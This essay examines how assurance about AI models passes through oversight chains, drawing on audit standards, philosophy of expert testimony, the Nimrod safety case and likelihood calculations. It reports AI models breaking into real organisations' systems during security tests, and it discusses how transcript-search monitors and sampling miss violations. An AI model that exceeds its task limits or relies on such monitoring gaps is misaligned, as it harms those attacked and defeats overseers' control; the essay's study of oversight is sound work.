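# Assurance when the overseer cannot inspect the evidence

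## Who is in an oversight chain, and who sees the evidence?

In assurance, someone outside an organisation reaches a conclusion about its claims so that a third party can have justified confidence in them. Shareholders rely on assurance when they read a company's audited accounts, as do airline passengers, who never see the test records of the aircraft they board. Decisions about artificial intelligence now need it too. A regulator may have to decide whether a company can release a new AI model, or an insurer whether to cover the damage the model might do, and neither can usually examine the evidence that the model is safe.

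The overseer is whoever must make a decision based on evidence it cannot examine itself, such as a regulator, a company's board or the public. The auditee is the organisation whose system or conduct is being assessed, which for AI is usually the developer. An intermediary is anyone who examines the evidence, or a report of it, and passes a conclusion on to someone who has not seen it. There are often several intermediaries, each relying on what the previous one passed on. An oversight chain is the sequence of people, organisations and tools through which evidence reaches the overseer as a conclusion.

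*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluation from auditing, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. A developer that tests its own model on a set of hacking exercises is evaluating it. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Much evaluation gives an overseer no assurance, because the developer does it alone and for its own use.

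### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance as a service began in accounting, as the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) noted in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Accountants still have the most exact rules for it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015, Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition) is an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial figures, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with the law. Under this standard, an engagement has at least three parties. The "responsible party" corresponds to the auditee, the "practitioner" to the intermediary, and the "intended users" to the overseer.

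The practitioner aims for one of two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce "engagement risk" to an acceptably low level. Engagement risk is the risk of reaching the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. The practitioner then gives a positive opinion, for instance that a developer's statement about its safety tests is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up to suggest that the statement is wrong. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a Kenyan accounting body's guide to a newer standard for sustainability reports, calls this a negative form of conclusion.

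The negative conclusion is much weaker than the positive one, though the two can sound alike to someone outside the profession. An auditor who had barely looked could truthfully write "Nothing came to our attention". Practitioners must therefore plan even limited work so that it raises users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", and must summarise in their report what they did. They may have mostly questioned the company's staff, examined fewer items, or used quarterly data instead of monthly. The resulting assurance can range from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable. Practitioners do not ordinarily quantify it, so an overseer has to read the summary of procedures to judge how strong a limited conclusion is.

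Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Accountants break engagement risk down into the chance that the information was prone to error, the chance that the company's controls failed to catch the error, and the chance that the practitioner's procedures missed it. Only the last depends directly on the practitioner's work. Brundage and colleagues apply assurance levels to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and use four levels instead of two. In their sample conclusion for the lowest level, which takes the negative form, the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

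### Why the overseer cannot look for itself

CDEI named two obstacles to checking claims about an AI system: people often have limited information, or they lack the specialist knowledge to judge it. A third obstacle is having more evidence than an overseer can review. It matters which obstacle an overseer faces, because fixing one may not fix the others.

Some evidence is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, which evaluates frontier models, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. An outside reader with every relevant qualification could still be unable to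 check METR's reasoning. In such cases, the developer can show the material to someone the overseer trusts, under terms that keep it secret, or try to prove the one fact that matters without disclosing the rest.

Other evidence is open to anyone but takes expertise to read. A minister with no training in machine learning learns little from a folder of model outputs, however complete. Publication helps only indirectly, by letting other experts read the evidence and object in public. The minister then has to decide which experts to believe, and so needs an interpreter and some way to judge whether that interpreter is good. CDEI treats this as a communication problem: how to convey evidence at the right level of complexity. It is separate from the information problem of finding out whether a system deserves trust.

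There can also be more evidence than anyone could read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many were over 10,000 words long. If half were that length, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about a working year to read that half.

Developers' own records are far larger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases, because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, beyond the three already disclosed. Anthropic found the set only later, while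 assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A rough scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a human reader would have needed more than 75 working years to read them. Anthropic's full access and ample expertise did not make this volume manageable. The remedies are sampling and automated search, and both require an estimate of what they miss.

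### From the transcripts to the minister

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a model that works for hours without supervision, and a minister has to decide whether to allow it. The decision depends largely on how often the model exceeds the limits of its task, for example by using a password it happens to find.

The developer runs the model through 40,000 test tasks. Each run leaves a transcript of what the model wrote, the commands it issued and the results that came back. Nobody gets closer to the evidence than this, but the reasoning the model wrote down may differ from whatever produced its behaviour. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own incidents. It first reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that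 belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said. Anyone who uses the transcripts also trusts that the test tasks resemble the work the model will do after release.

The developer's analysts cannot read 40,000 transcripts, so they have another AI model search them for violations. The model flags 600. The analysts read 200 of these, picked at random, and find 12 real violations, which suggests about 36 among all 600. In a separate trial, they gave the model 50 violations they had written, and it caught 45. Correcting for the misses, they estimate 40 violations in total, or one transcript in a thousand. The analysts have read only 200 transcripts themselves, and they trust that the model catches real violations as reliably as invented ones. If it catches only half of the real ones, the true number is about 72, nearly two in a thousand, and the 200 transcripts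 would not reveal the difference.

The estimate then goes into a risk report, in which the developer argues that release is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The section of Anthropic's report on models acting against their developers' intentions has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. In the invented report, the one-in-a-thousand figure takes up a line, and the trial of the search tool is in an appendix. Its writers have seen the analysts' results and a few striking transcripts. They trust the count, and they decide which doubts to mention and how prominently.

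The evidence an outside evaluator sees depends on the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. METR's earlier review of the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) also drew on public research and METR's own measurements of the model. The evaluator in the invented example has six weeks, the full report and 100 transcripts drawn at random. It checks the arithmetic, finds no violations in the transcripts, and concludes that the risk is low provided the search tool works as described. The sample is too small to show much about whether the tool does. Even if two runs in every thousand contained a violation, a random sample of 100 would contain none about four times in five. The evaluator therefore takes the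 tool's catch rate on trust, and its conclusion on that point repeats the developer's.

The regulator's staff receive the evaluator's twenty-page review, with some passages blacked out at the developer's request. They can question the evaluator but cannot see the transcripts. They condense the review into a four-page briefing and cut the proviso about the search tool to half a sentence. They trust that the evaluator was competent and free to write what it thought, and that the blacked-out passages would not change the overall assessment.

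The minister reads in the briefing's opening paragraph that independent experts have examined the model and consider the risk low. The minister takes everything behind that statement on trust, including a search tool they have never heard of. The statement is also slightly wrong, because the experts examined 100 of the 40,000 transcripts and a report about the model.

The analysts in this chain had too much material to read, the regulator's staff could not see confidential material, and the minister lacked the expertise to assess the evidence. Nobody lied or was especially careless. Giving the minister's office full access to the developer's files would do little to improve the decision, because the minister would still lack the expertise to assess them. A law forcing the developer to publish every transcript would remove the secrecy, but the regulator's staff would then need their own search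 tool and some reason to trust it more than the developer's.

### Epistemic dependence

The minister now believes that the model is safe enough, but holds none of the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Plato and Locke both considered the word of others an inferior basis for belief, because the hearer does not check the report and depends on the speaker's reliability and sincerity. John Hardwig (1985) defended such beliefs in *Epistemic Dependence*. He argued that if A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B can rationally believe it too. For Hardwig, this holds even if B has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, and would not understand A's evidence if shown it.

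His main argument is that the alternative is absurd. In any complex society more is known than one person can check, so if borrowed reasons did not count, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. Thinking for oneself on every subject would not help, because it would lead to crude and untested opinions.

Hardwig requires a chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that is important for oversight chains. B's reasons for trusting A show that A knows what he is talking about, but the case for the claim itself is no stronger after B hears of A's evidence than it was before. If B checks up on A by asking a third expert, B has only "extended and refined" the reliance on experts.

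A reliable expert's word is evidence in the ordinary sense of probability, and the minister should become more confident on learning that a competent evaluator found the risk low. Hardwig anticipated this objection and thought his argument held either way, because B's reasons still depend logically on A's. The invented chain supports him on this point. The developer, the evaluator, the regulator's staff and the minister all accept the figure of one in a thousand, but it comes from a single estimate, so their agreement does not amount to four independent estimates.

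It is less clear whether that chain meets Hardwig's condition. His example of scattered evidence was a physics paper with 99 authors, who had isolated 47 events of interest from more than two million pictures. Many of them would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig left open whether each author knows the result at second hand or only the group knows it. But the physicists had at least divided the analysis among themselves. In the invented case, more than 39,000 of the transcripts have had no human reader, and for those the chain ends at a piece of software.

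Hardwig also granted that deference can go wrong. Laypeople can fall for false experts, and they have no method for choosing between the best experts when those experts disagree. They may also have good reason not to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He observed that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test an argument regardless of the motives of the person making it. An overseer cannot test the argument, so it has to care about an intermediary's independence, meaning freedom from the auditee's money, control and influence, more than a fellow expert might.

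Researchers in scalable oversight study the same problem with an AI in the expert's place. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the problem as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Researchers have tested methods such as debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such a protocol in production.

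## How can a non-expert judge an expert's work?

Hardwig thought that laypeople have no way to choose between the best experts when those experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was a little more hopeful. He imagined a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other, has no opinions on the subject worth using, and cannot learn it before having to decide. The minister in the invented case would be in this position if an academic wrote that the developer's search tool probably misses half the real violations, and the developer denied it.

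Some philosophers hold that a person's word always gives the hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. That does not help when two speakers contradict each other, because the hearer cannot believe both. The hearer has to find out something about the speakers, and this can greatly affect whether to believe them. In one of Goldman's examples, someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a bystander describe the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the bystander is blindfolded.

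Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate their competence (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He did not claim that the list was complete.

### Arguments, interests and track records

Much of any expert's argument consists of what Goldman called esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. The novice also has trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, but can still watch how two experts argue with each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman called this dialectical superiority, and he was cautious about it because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are.

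Confidentiality makes success in debate an even weaker guide to who is right in disputes about AI. The developer's staff can answer the academic using files the academic has never seen, and the academic cannot rebut those answers. The developer would therefore seem to win whether or not it was right. But a non-expert can understand some of the relevant facts, such as that the outside evaluator read 100 of the 40,000 transcripts.

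Information about an expert's interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An overseer can usually find out who pays an AI evaluator, but a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to see. Goldman mentioned research communities that habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders in order to attract funding. AI evaluators may also have trained together and worked for the same few employers, so they could share a mistaken view of which tests matter even if none of them has a reason to mislead anyone.

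Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who cannot tell which answers in a field are correct seems unable to tell who has been right in the past. His solution was that a statement only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the right repair can see that the car now runs. If someone keeps getting such questions right, luck is a poor explanation, especially when the questions have thousands of possible answers.

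Non-experts can learn little about an evaluator from a few years of its predictions about rare disasters. Suppose one evaluator gives a new model a 1% chance of causing a serious incident within a year, and another gives it 10%. The first therefore puts the chance of a year without an incident at 99%, and the second at 90%, so such a year would favour the first by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about two dozen such years, or two dozen comparable models, to favour the first by ten to one. Developers replace their models long before that, and an evaluator's record on older models may be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. A single incident would favour the second evaluator by ten to one, but only if someone noticed it, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models missed one.

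Estimates of common events are easier to check. The hypothetical developer's estimate of one violation per thousand tasks could be tested within weeks of release if somebody counted violations with a better method than the original search tool. An overseer who wants evaluators to have track records could ask them for predictions like this along with their opinion on catastrophe. A good record on common violations would still be only indirect evidence of how well an evaluator predicts rare ones.

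Novices can also use other experts' track records to judge experts who have none. Goldman argued that once novices have verified a few experts, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for. Credentials rest on this kind of inference. A certifying body passes candidates who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so a credential amounts to agreement with the certifier. In a field as young as AI evaluation, few certifiers would have a verified record themselves.

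### When agreement counts as evidence

Goldman argued that numbers alone cannot settle a dispute between experts. On his view, the minister would need more than a majority of experts siding with the evaluator against the academic. Goldman proved the point for an extreme case, in which a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet learning that a follower agrees with the guru gives a novice no further reason to believe the guru.

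The proof compares how likely the experts' agreement would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The larger this ratio, the stronger the evidence. Let H be the claim that a model is safe, and let X and Y stand for two evaluators' each endorsing it. Then:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The first bracket is the evidence from X alone. The second is whatever Y adds. Suppose X endorses 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 3. Y only reads X's report and, once X has endorsed a model, goes along 80% of the time whether the model is safe or not. Y's bracket is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1, and the total remains 3. Y sometimes dissents and still contributes nothing. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If Y instead runs separate tests, and goes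 along with X on 80% of safe models but only 40% of unsafe ones, the total doubles to 6. Complete independence is therefore unnecessary, but Y must have some chance of catching an error that X missed. (The effect of partial dependence along a whole chain is a larger calculation.)

A second person can check the first person's conclusion in two ways. One is to use separate evidence, such as another eyewitness's account or a separate experiment. The other is to look for objections to the first person's reasoning that the first person never considered. So a reviewer who works only from a developer's report can still add something, as long as the reviewer would have objected to a bad report.

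When experts disagree, they usually divide unevenly, so a novice needs to know how reliable and independent the experts on each side are. A small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a large group that follows a few leaders. For example, Goldman argued that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, this would not give a novice reason to side with the creationists.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence distinguish good experts from bad ones, but objects that using them well takes expertise the novice lacks. In disputes over climate change, for example, well-prepared debaters for industry can outshine real scientists. People who reject the scientific consensus often accept that most experts disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. A novice then has to judge whether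 the scientists are independent enough of each other.

Non-experts struggle to tell whether experts defer to each other too much, because good science involves a great deal of deference. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work, and biologists rely on evolutionary theory without being specialists in it. The right amount of deference differs between glaciology and computational linguistics, and even between parts of one discipline, so only someone who knows the field can say when there is too much. Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria for judging experts to extend trust they already have to new sources. The criteria therefore don't help those who most need them, such as people who don't know whom to trust or who already trust the wrong side.

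This objection is persuasive where the charge is that a whole field has gone wrong, but an overseer of AI often has the narrower question of whether a particular evaluator did any checking of its own. The overseer can ask the evaluator whether it ran the model itself, and anyone can understand the answer. The answer would not reveal that two evaluators used the same faulty method, but it would expose an evaluator who merely repeats the developer and whose second opinion is therefore worth nothing. A regulator can also set the terms on which the expert works, which Goldman's novice cannot do.

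### How financial auditors rely on other people's work

Accountants have written detailed rules for judging experts' work, because company accounts often depend on matters outside accounting, such as the size of an oil field or the cost of future pensions. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 620 covers specialists the auditor brings in. A different standard covers specialists the company hired to help prepare its figures, and the auditor treats their work as part of the company's own evidence.

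Under ISA 620, the auditor first decides whether the audit needs outside expertise. If it does, the auditor must evaluate whether the specialist is competent, able to do the job, and objective. For a specialist from outside the firm, this includes asking about interests and relationships that might threaten objectivity. The auditor must also learn enough about the field to define the work and judge whether the result is adequate. The two then agree, in writing where appropriate, on the scope of the work, who does what, and how they will communicate.

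The auditor considers whether the specialist's conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence. The auditor also considers whether any important assumptions and methods the specialist relied on make sense in the circumstances, and whether any important source data are relevant, complete and accurate. If the auditor finds the work inadequate, they have to arrange more of it or get the evidence another way.

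The auditor needs to know what the valuation depends on, but does not need to be able to redo it. In the invented case, the evaluator's conclusion depended on the assumption that the search tool catches real violations as reliably as it catches the 50 that the analysts wrote. If the regulatory staff had followed ISA 620, they would have had to ask whether this assumption was reasonable, but they only shortened it to half a sentence.

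The auditor is solely responsible for the opinion, however much it depends on the specialist's work. If the opinion is clean, the auditor must not mention the specialist in the report unless the law requires it, because a reader might think the auditor had handed over part of the responsibility. The minister's briefing, by contrast, cited independent experts as the reason to be reassured.

A related standard, ISA 600, covers auditors who rely on other auditors. A multinational may have subsidiaries in thirty countries, each with a local audit team. The revised standard, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2023, makes the group auditor responsible for identifying the risks of misstatement across the whole group and deciding what audit work they require. The group auditor confirms that the local teams are competent and will meet the independence rules, tells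 them about the relevant risks, and sets how large an error they may tolerate in their part. The local teams report their findings, including uncorrected errors and signs of management bias. The group auditor then decides whether their work is adequate and whether to review more of their files.

If local law or an uncooperative owner blocks access to people or records, the group auditor has to find another source of evidence or consider what the gap means for the audit opinion. The regulator's staff in the invented case had no such rule. They could not see the transcripts, but this did not change what they told the minister.

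In January 2025, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants published rules on external experts, which apply from December 2026. Under the rules, accountants may not use an expert's work if they find that the expert lacks competence, capability or objectivity, or if they cannot get enough information to tell. An overseer under time pressure might otherwise be inclined to overlook such doubts.

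Auditors do not always use specialists as the standards intend. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015), Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous interviewed experienced auditors about how they check figures such as the value of an asset with no market price. The auditors tended to verify pieces of management's calculation one by one instead of asking critically whether the whole estimate was reasonable. For *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (2020), Griffith interviewed auditors and the valuation specialists who work with them, and found that auditors tried to make the specialists' work conform to the auditors' own view.

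Interviews cannot show how often auditors miss a wrong figure, but they do suggest a problem that Goldman's novice does not have. The novice only listens to the expert, whereas an auditor commissions the expert, defines the question and writes up the answer, and can weaken an inconvenient finding at any of those points.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating the loss for *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. The danger came from design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

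The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The Nimrod's took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

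BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hot duct, listed as Hazard H73, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE did little more than vaguely recommend further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

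The customer was the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft. The team put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision. It signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully or otherwise checking what had been done, and it failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. In the third phase, the team itself had to decide what to do about the outstanding risks, and it classed Hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

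QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Independent noted that QinetiQ had once been part of the ministry. The company never clarified its role, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Each organisation assumed something it could have checked. BAE's staff, like most people involved, assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that one of the people responsible was prepared to "draw a veil" over the gaps for that reason. Haddon-Cave (2013) later said in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, that the ministry had assumed it could relax once it had given the task to the manufacturer.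 At the handover, the project team and QinetiQ both accepted BAE's account of its own work.

The safety case would have looked strong to a minister using Goldman's criteria. The manufacturer had written it, the owner had accepted it, and an independent technical firm, QinetiQ, had approved it. But QinetiQ's approval could not depend on what was in reports it had not read. QinetiQ was close to what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and it also resembled his blindfolded bystander.

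The track record was misleading as well. For much of those 30 years the aircraft did not yet have all three of the design changes, and by the end it was older and in heavier use. There had also been warnings. Nimrods leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to regard it as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Because the record led people to assume the aircraft was safe, the safety case, which was the one piece of work supposed to test that record, became a paperwork exercise.

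Anyone who went through the reports could have worked out the share of hazards still open, although BAE Systems' dishonesty at the handover could have deceived even a careful reader about other things. A minister with no knowledge of aircraft could have asked how many hazards were still open and whether the adviser had read the reports. Haddon-Cave advised the oil industry to ask exactly such questions ("Can you show me?", "Can you prove it?") and never to outsource its thinking along with the work. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised.

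### Accrediting AI assurers

Passengers and shareholders rely on professions that admit, train and discipline their members, rather than questioning experts in this way themselves. Several organisations want such a profession for AI assurance. Certification, which is easily confused with accreditation, recognises that an individual is competent, usually after training and an examination. Accreditation is an official body's finding that an organisation can do assurance work and meets the relevant standards.

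*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines what an AI assurance profession would need. It draws on interviews with 15 people who work on AI assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurers should validate claims about an AI system's performance and risk. They also agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but did not agree on how much of each they need or how to apply them in practice.

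Many of them favoured certification and accreditation, in line with earlier research, but disagreed about who should provide them. Some doubted that certificates would make assurers' practices consistent enough to be more effective. Groves and her co-authors conclude that neither is a "silver bullet". They recommend separate certification tracks, because assessing AI in finance takes different skills from assessing it in social media. A minister would therefore have to check what a certificate covers. One earned by testing hiring software for bias would be poor evidence that its holder can judge whether a model would break into computers.

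Fifteen interviews cannot show whether accreditation improves assurance, and most of the experts had a professional stake in the field's growth. Goldman gave a more general warning about credentials, citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had argued that the expertise of many mental health professionals was scientifically in doubt despite the profession's many credentials. A credential is only as reliable as the certifier's methods, which may be faulty if nobody has tested them against results.

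Competence was also only part of what went wrong with the Nimrod. The ministry could have learned from a certificate that QinetiQ's staff knew how to review a safety case, but not that they hadn't reviewed this one. To discover that, an overseer needs details of the particular job, such as what the assurer read, how long the work took and what the assurer accepted without checking.

Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. Its paper *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular assessments of assurers' competence, public registers of members, complaints procedures, whistleblower protection, peer review and published disciplinary outcomes. It also suggests that assurers carry professional indemnity insurance once the market can offer it. A non-expert can use such a register without understanding the work, because it shows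 whether anyone has complained about an assurer and what happened next. An empty disciplinary record is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the assurer is careful or that nobody has checked its work.

Partnership on AI suggests that professional bodies consider membership agreements that give them access to information about members' clients. With that access, a body could reopen a random sample of old assessments and publish how often its members had signed off on evidence they had not examined. AI assurers would then have a track record within a year or two, without anyone having to wait for a disaster.

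## How do errors build up or cancel along the chain?

If a professional body reopened enough of an evaluator's old assessments, it could estimate how often the evaluator passes unsafe systems and how often it flags safe ones. An overseer could then work out how much a pass should reassure it, and how much of that reassurance remains after others have relayed the verdict or repeated the work.

Suppose 10% of the AI systems that developers submit for approval are unsafe, and an evaluator catches 80% of the unsafe systems and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, the evaluator passes 20 of the 100 unsafe ones and 810 of the 900 safe ones. If the minister hears directly from the evaluator that a system has passed, the chance that it is unsafe is 20 in 830, or 2.4%. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with others.

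### Relaying a verdict

Now put a go-between, such as the regulator's staff, between the evaluator and the minister. The go-between relays every pass, but suppresses a share s of the alarms and reports those systems as passes too. The minister then hears "pass" with these probabilities:

P(pass reported | unsafe) = 0.2 + 0.8s

P(pass reported | safe) = 0.9 + 0.1s

If the go-between suppresses one alarm in ten, the minister hears of 28 passes for unsafe systems and 819 for safe ones, so the risk after a reported pass is 3.3%. If it suppresses half, the risk is 6.6%. If it suppresses every alarm (s = 1), the minister always hears "pass", and the risk is 10%, as if there had been no evaluation. Small losses also add up along a chain. With three go-betweens who each suppress a tenth of the alarms that reach them, the risk is 4.8%. That is twice the 2.4% it would be if the minister heard directly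 from the evaluator, but a minister who doesn't know about the suppression will still believe the risk is 2.4%.

Some errors cancel, because the minister gets the right answer when a go-between suppresses a false alarm. The total number of wrong verdicts falls as suppression increases. The evaluator alone gets 110 of the 1,000 systems wrong (20 misses and 90 false alarms), while a go-between who suppresses every alarm gets 100 wrong. But all 100 are unsafe systems reported as safe, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge an oversight chain.

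Hiring a better evaluator does little to help. Even if the evaluator never made a mistake, a go-between who suppressed half the alarms would report 50 unsafe systems as passes along with the 900 safe ones. The risk after a reported pass would be 5.3%, more than double the risk after hearing directly from the fallible evaluator. Once a go-between suppresses more than about 22% of alarms, no improvement in the evaluator can bring the risk back down to that of hearing directly from the fallible one.

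This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. If a go-between's report depends on the system only through the evaluator's verdict, the report cannot contain more information about the system than the verdict did. The minister starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a system is safe, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The evaluator's verdict removes 0.16 bits on average, but only 0.065 if half the alarms are lost on the way.

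The go-between's report is always a response to a pass, an alarm or some mixture of the two. A pass is 4.5 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, and an alarm is 8 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one. The strength as evidence of a report based on a mixture must therefore lie between those two.

The theorem doesn't apply if the go-between also tests the system, because the go-between is then a second evaluator. The theorem also covers only how much information a report contains, not how much of it the reader can understand. A minister may well learn more from a clear four-page briefing than from the twenty-page review behind it, even though the briefing contains less information.

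### The weight of a witness's word

Courts deal with the same problem whenever they hear a witness. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore began charting chains of legal reasoning in 1913. David Schum, who took up Wigmore's work, used the term "cascaded inference" for reasoning that takes more than one step from the evidence to the conclusion. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, give the example of a witness who testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime. Jurors have to judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there suggests guilt. Confusing testimony about an event with the event itself leads to mistakes.

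Let a be the probability of the event if the defendant is guilty, and b its probability if the defendant is innocent. Let h be the chance that the witness reports the event if it happened, and f the chance that the witness reports it if it did not. In the simplest case, h and f are the same whether or not the defendant is guilty. The testimony then favours guilt by this ratio:

L = [f + a(h − f)] / [f + b(h − f)]

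Suppose the event always happens if the defendant is guilty and never otherwise. Then a is 1, b is 0, and L is h/f. A reliable witness to such an event can be almost decisive, but no event can give testimony more weight than h/f. In the minister's case, the event is the evaluator's pass. The go-between always reports a real pass, so h is 1, and reports an alarm as a pass with probability s, so f is s. The limit is 1/s. If the go-between suppresses half the alarms, a reported pass can't favour safety by more than two to one.

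A chain is never stronger than its weakest link. Schum and Martin found that if each step depends only on the one before it, a weak link does as much damage near the conclusion as near the evidence.

A witness's report is weaker evidence when the reported behaviour is rare, even if the witness is equally reliable. Suppose that 40% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones show some behaviour, and that a witness reports it 90% of the time when it happens and 10% of the time when it does not. The report favours "unsafe" by 2.3 to 1. If only 4% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones show the behaviour, seeing it directly would be as strong evidence as before, but the report favours "unsafe" by only 1.2 to 1, because most reports would be false. An overseer therefore needs a more credible source for a claim that a model tried to copy itself than for a claim about something models often do.

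Silence can also be strong evidence. Schum and Martin showed that a witness's refusal to answer, or a party's failure to produce evidence, can justify a larger change of opinion than specific testimony would. Suppose the go-between must forward the evaluator's verdict word for word or forward nothing. It can still withhold half the alarms, but it can no longer change them to passes. If it always forwards passes, silence means there was an alarm, and the minister should put the risk at 47%, the same as after a reported alarm. Innocent explanations for silence weaken the inference. If a fifth of passes were also lost in transit, silence would imply a risk of only 18%.

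Much of the evidence in a real case is about other evidence. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Schum (2013) describes how he and Jay Kadane analysed the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed for murder in 1927. They sorted 395 items of evidence from the trial and afterwards, and judged that 231 bore only on the strength of other items. The test of the search tool in the invented developer's appendix is also evidence about other evidence.

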